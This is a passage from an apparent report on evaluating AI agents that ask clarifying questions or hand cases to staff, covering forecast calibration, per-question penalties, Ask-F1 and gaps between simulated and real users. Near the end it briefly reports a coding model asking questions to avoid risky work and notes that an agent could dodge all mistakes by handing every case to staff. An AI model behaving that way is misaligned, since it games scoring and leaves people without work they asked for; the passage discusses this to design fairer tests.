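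An agent can't use such a forecast to choose which cases to hand over to staff. If it handed over cases with forecasts below 60%, it would hand over none of them, and with a limit of 70% it would hand over all of them. The forecast also doesn't show whether a credit is the better action, because refusing would succeed in 68.0% of the same cases.

The forecast is reliable only while cases keep reaching the agent in the same way. For example, the 82.0% success rate in the staff's log is a calibrated forecast only for customers staff chose to credit.

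A company that can link the flag to past cases can check the forecast's calibration separately for flagged and unflagged accounts. If it doesn't know about the flag, it can group cases by what staff say they would have done, as in the earlier test for undocumented expertise. The forecast would be too low for customers whom staff would have credited and far too high for the others.

### Scoring questions fairly

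A test that rewards only success encourages an agent to ask about everything. Suppose half of the desk's test cases tell the agent whether the account has a flag and the other half don't. An agent's score is its success rate minus a fixed penalty times the average number of questions it asks per case.

| What the agent does | Success | Score if questions are free | Score at 1 point per question | Score at 4 points per question |
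|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 71.5% | 71.5 | 70.5 | 67.5 |
| Asks only if the information is missing | 71.5% | 71.5 | 71.0 | 69.5 |
| Never asks | 69.75% | 69.75 | 69.75 | 69.75 |

If questions carry no penalty, an agent that always asks scores the same as one that asks only when necessary. The two would also score the same under any penalty if every case were incomplete, because both would ask every time. The test therefore needs both complete cases and a penalty per question, which should reflect the staff time and delay involved. If the penalty is larger than the 3.5 points a question gains, the agent is right not to ask.

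Trinh and colleagues penalise unnecessary questions with a score called Ask-F1. It combines *precision*, the share of questions that target a missing fact, with *recall*, the share of missing facts the agent obtains:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

An agent that finds 80% of the missing facts but asks 50 questions, of which only 8% are relevant, scores 14.5%. But every task in this benchmark has missing facts, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can recognise that it already knows enough. The score also gives every missing fact equal weight, although the twins show that some facts aren't worth asking about.

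An agent can ask fewer questions without getting worse results. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to prefer questions that were relevant to a programming task and that users could answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% while asking 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

Agents can also misjudge when to look for information. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) introduces a grid game in which agents spend energy to see further or reveal hidden squares. The stronger models did this mostly in the first few steps and then nearly stopped, although conditions changed every 25 steps.

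A penalty for each question also discourages agents from asking questions just to avoid risky work, which Cursor's coding model did. Handing over a case needs a penalty too, because otherwise an agent could avoid every mistake by leaving all the work to staff. T-Tech's critic would do this if its threshold were strict enough.

### Simulated staff and customers

Most of these tests use a language model to play the person who answers the agent's questions, and such models are unusually helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and complained less when a conversation went wrong. The ones that the researchers examined as judges often rated the agents more favourably than people did. An agent that rarely asks questions could therefore do better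 in a simulation than with real customers.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on online-shopping tasks. Agents did worse with simulated users than with people on hard tasks, and better on moderately difficult ones. Replacing the model that played the user changed agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points, so results from different simulators may not be comparable. The simulated users were least realistic as substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English.

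*From Questions to Decisions* includes a similar comparison for staff, in which 19 people played the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at the problem without giving the missing fact. A standard simulated operator did so in 7%. The researchers then adjusted the simulator to imitate the recorded sessions, which raised its figure to 48% and roughly halved the overall difference between its replies and people's.

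Even those sessions were easier than real work. The participants had the missing facts and a check of each plan on their screens. A staff member at the desk would have to open the account, and might not think to mention an unwritten rule she follows by habit. Staff could also be wrong. If they misreported the flag one time in ten, an agent that trusted them would succeed in 70.55% of cases instead of 71.5%, which is no better than handing the cases over.

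The benefit of clarification can also depend on the rest of the system. *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) had agents question a simulated developer before another model turned the request into a formal specification. The questions improved results with some combinations of models but not others, and the study didn't test human developers. A company could use simulated staff to narrow a long list of agents, but it would need to have real staff answer the remaining agents' questions, and to record how long each answer took and whether it was correct.
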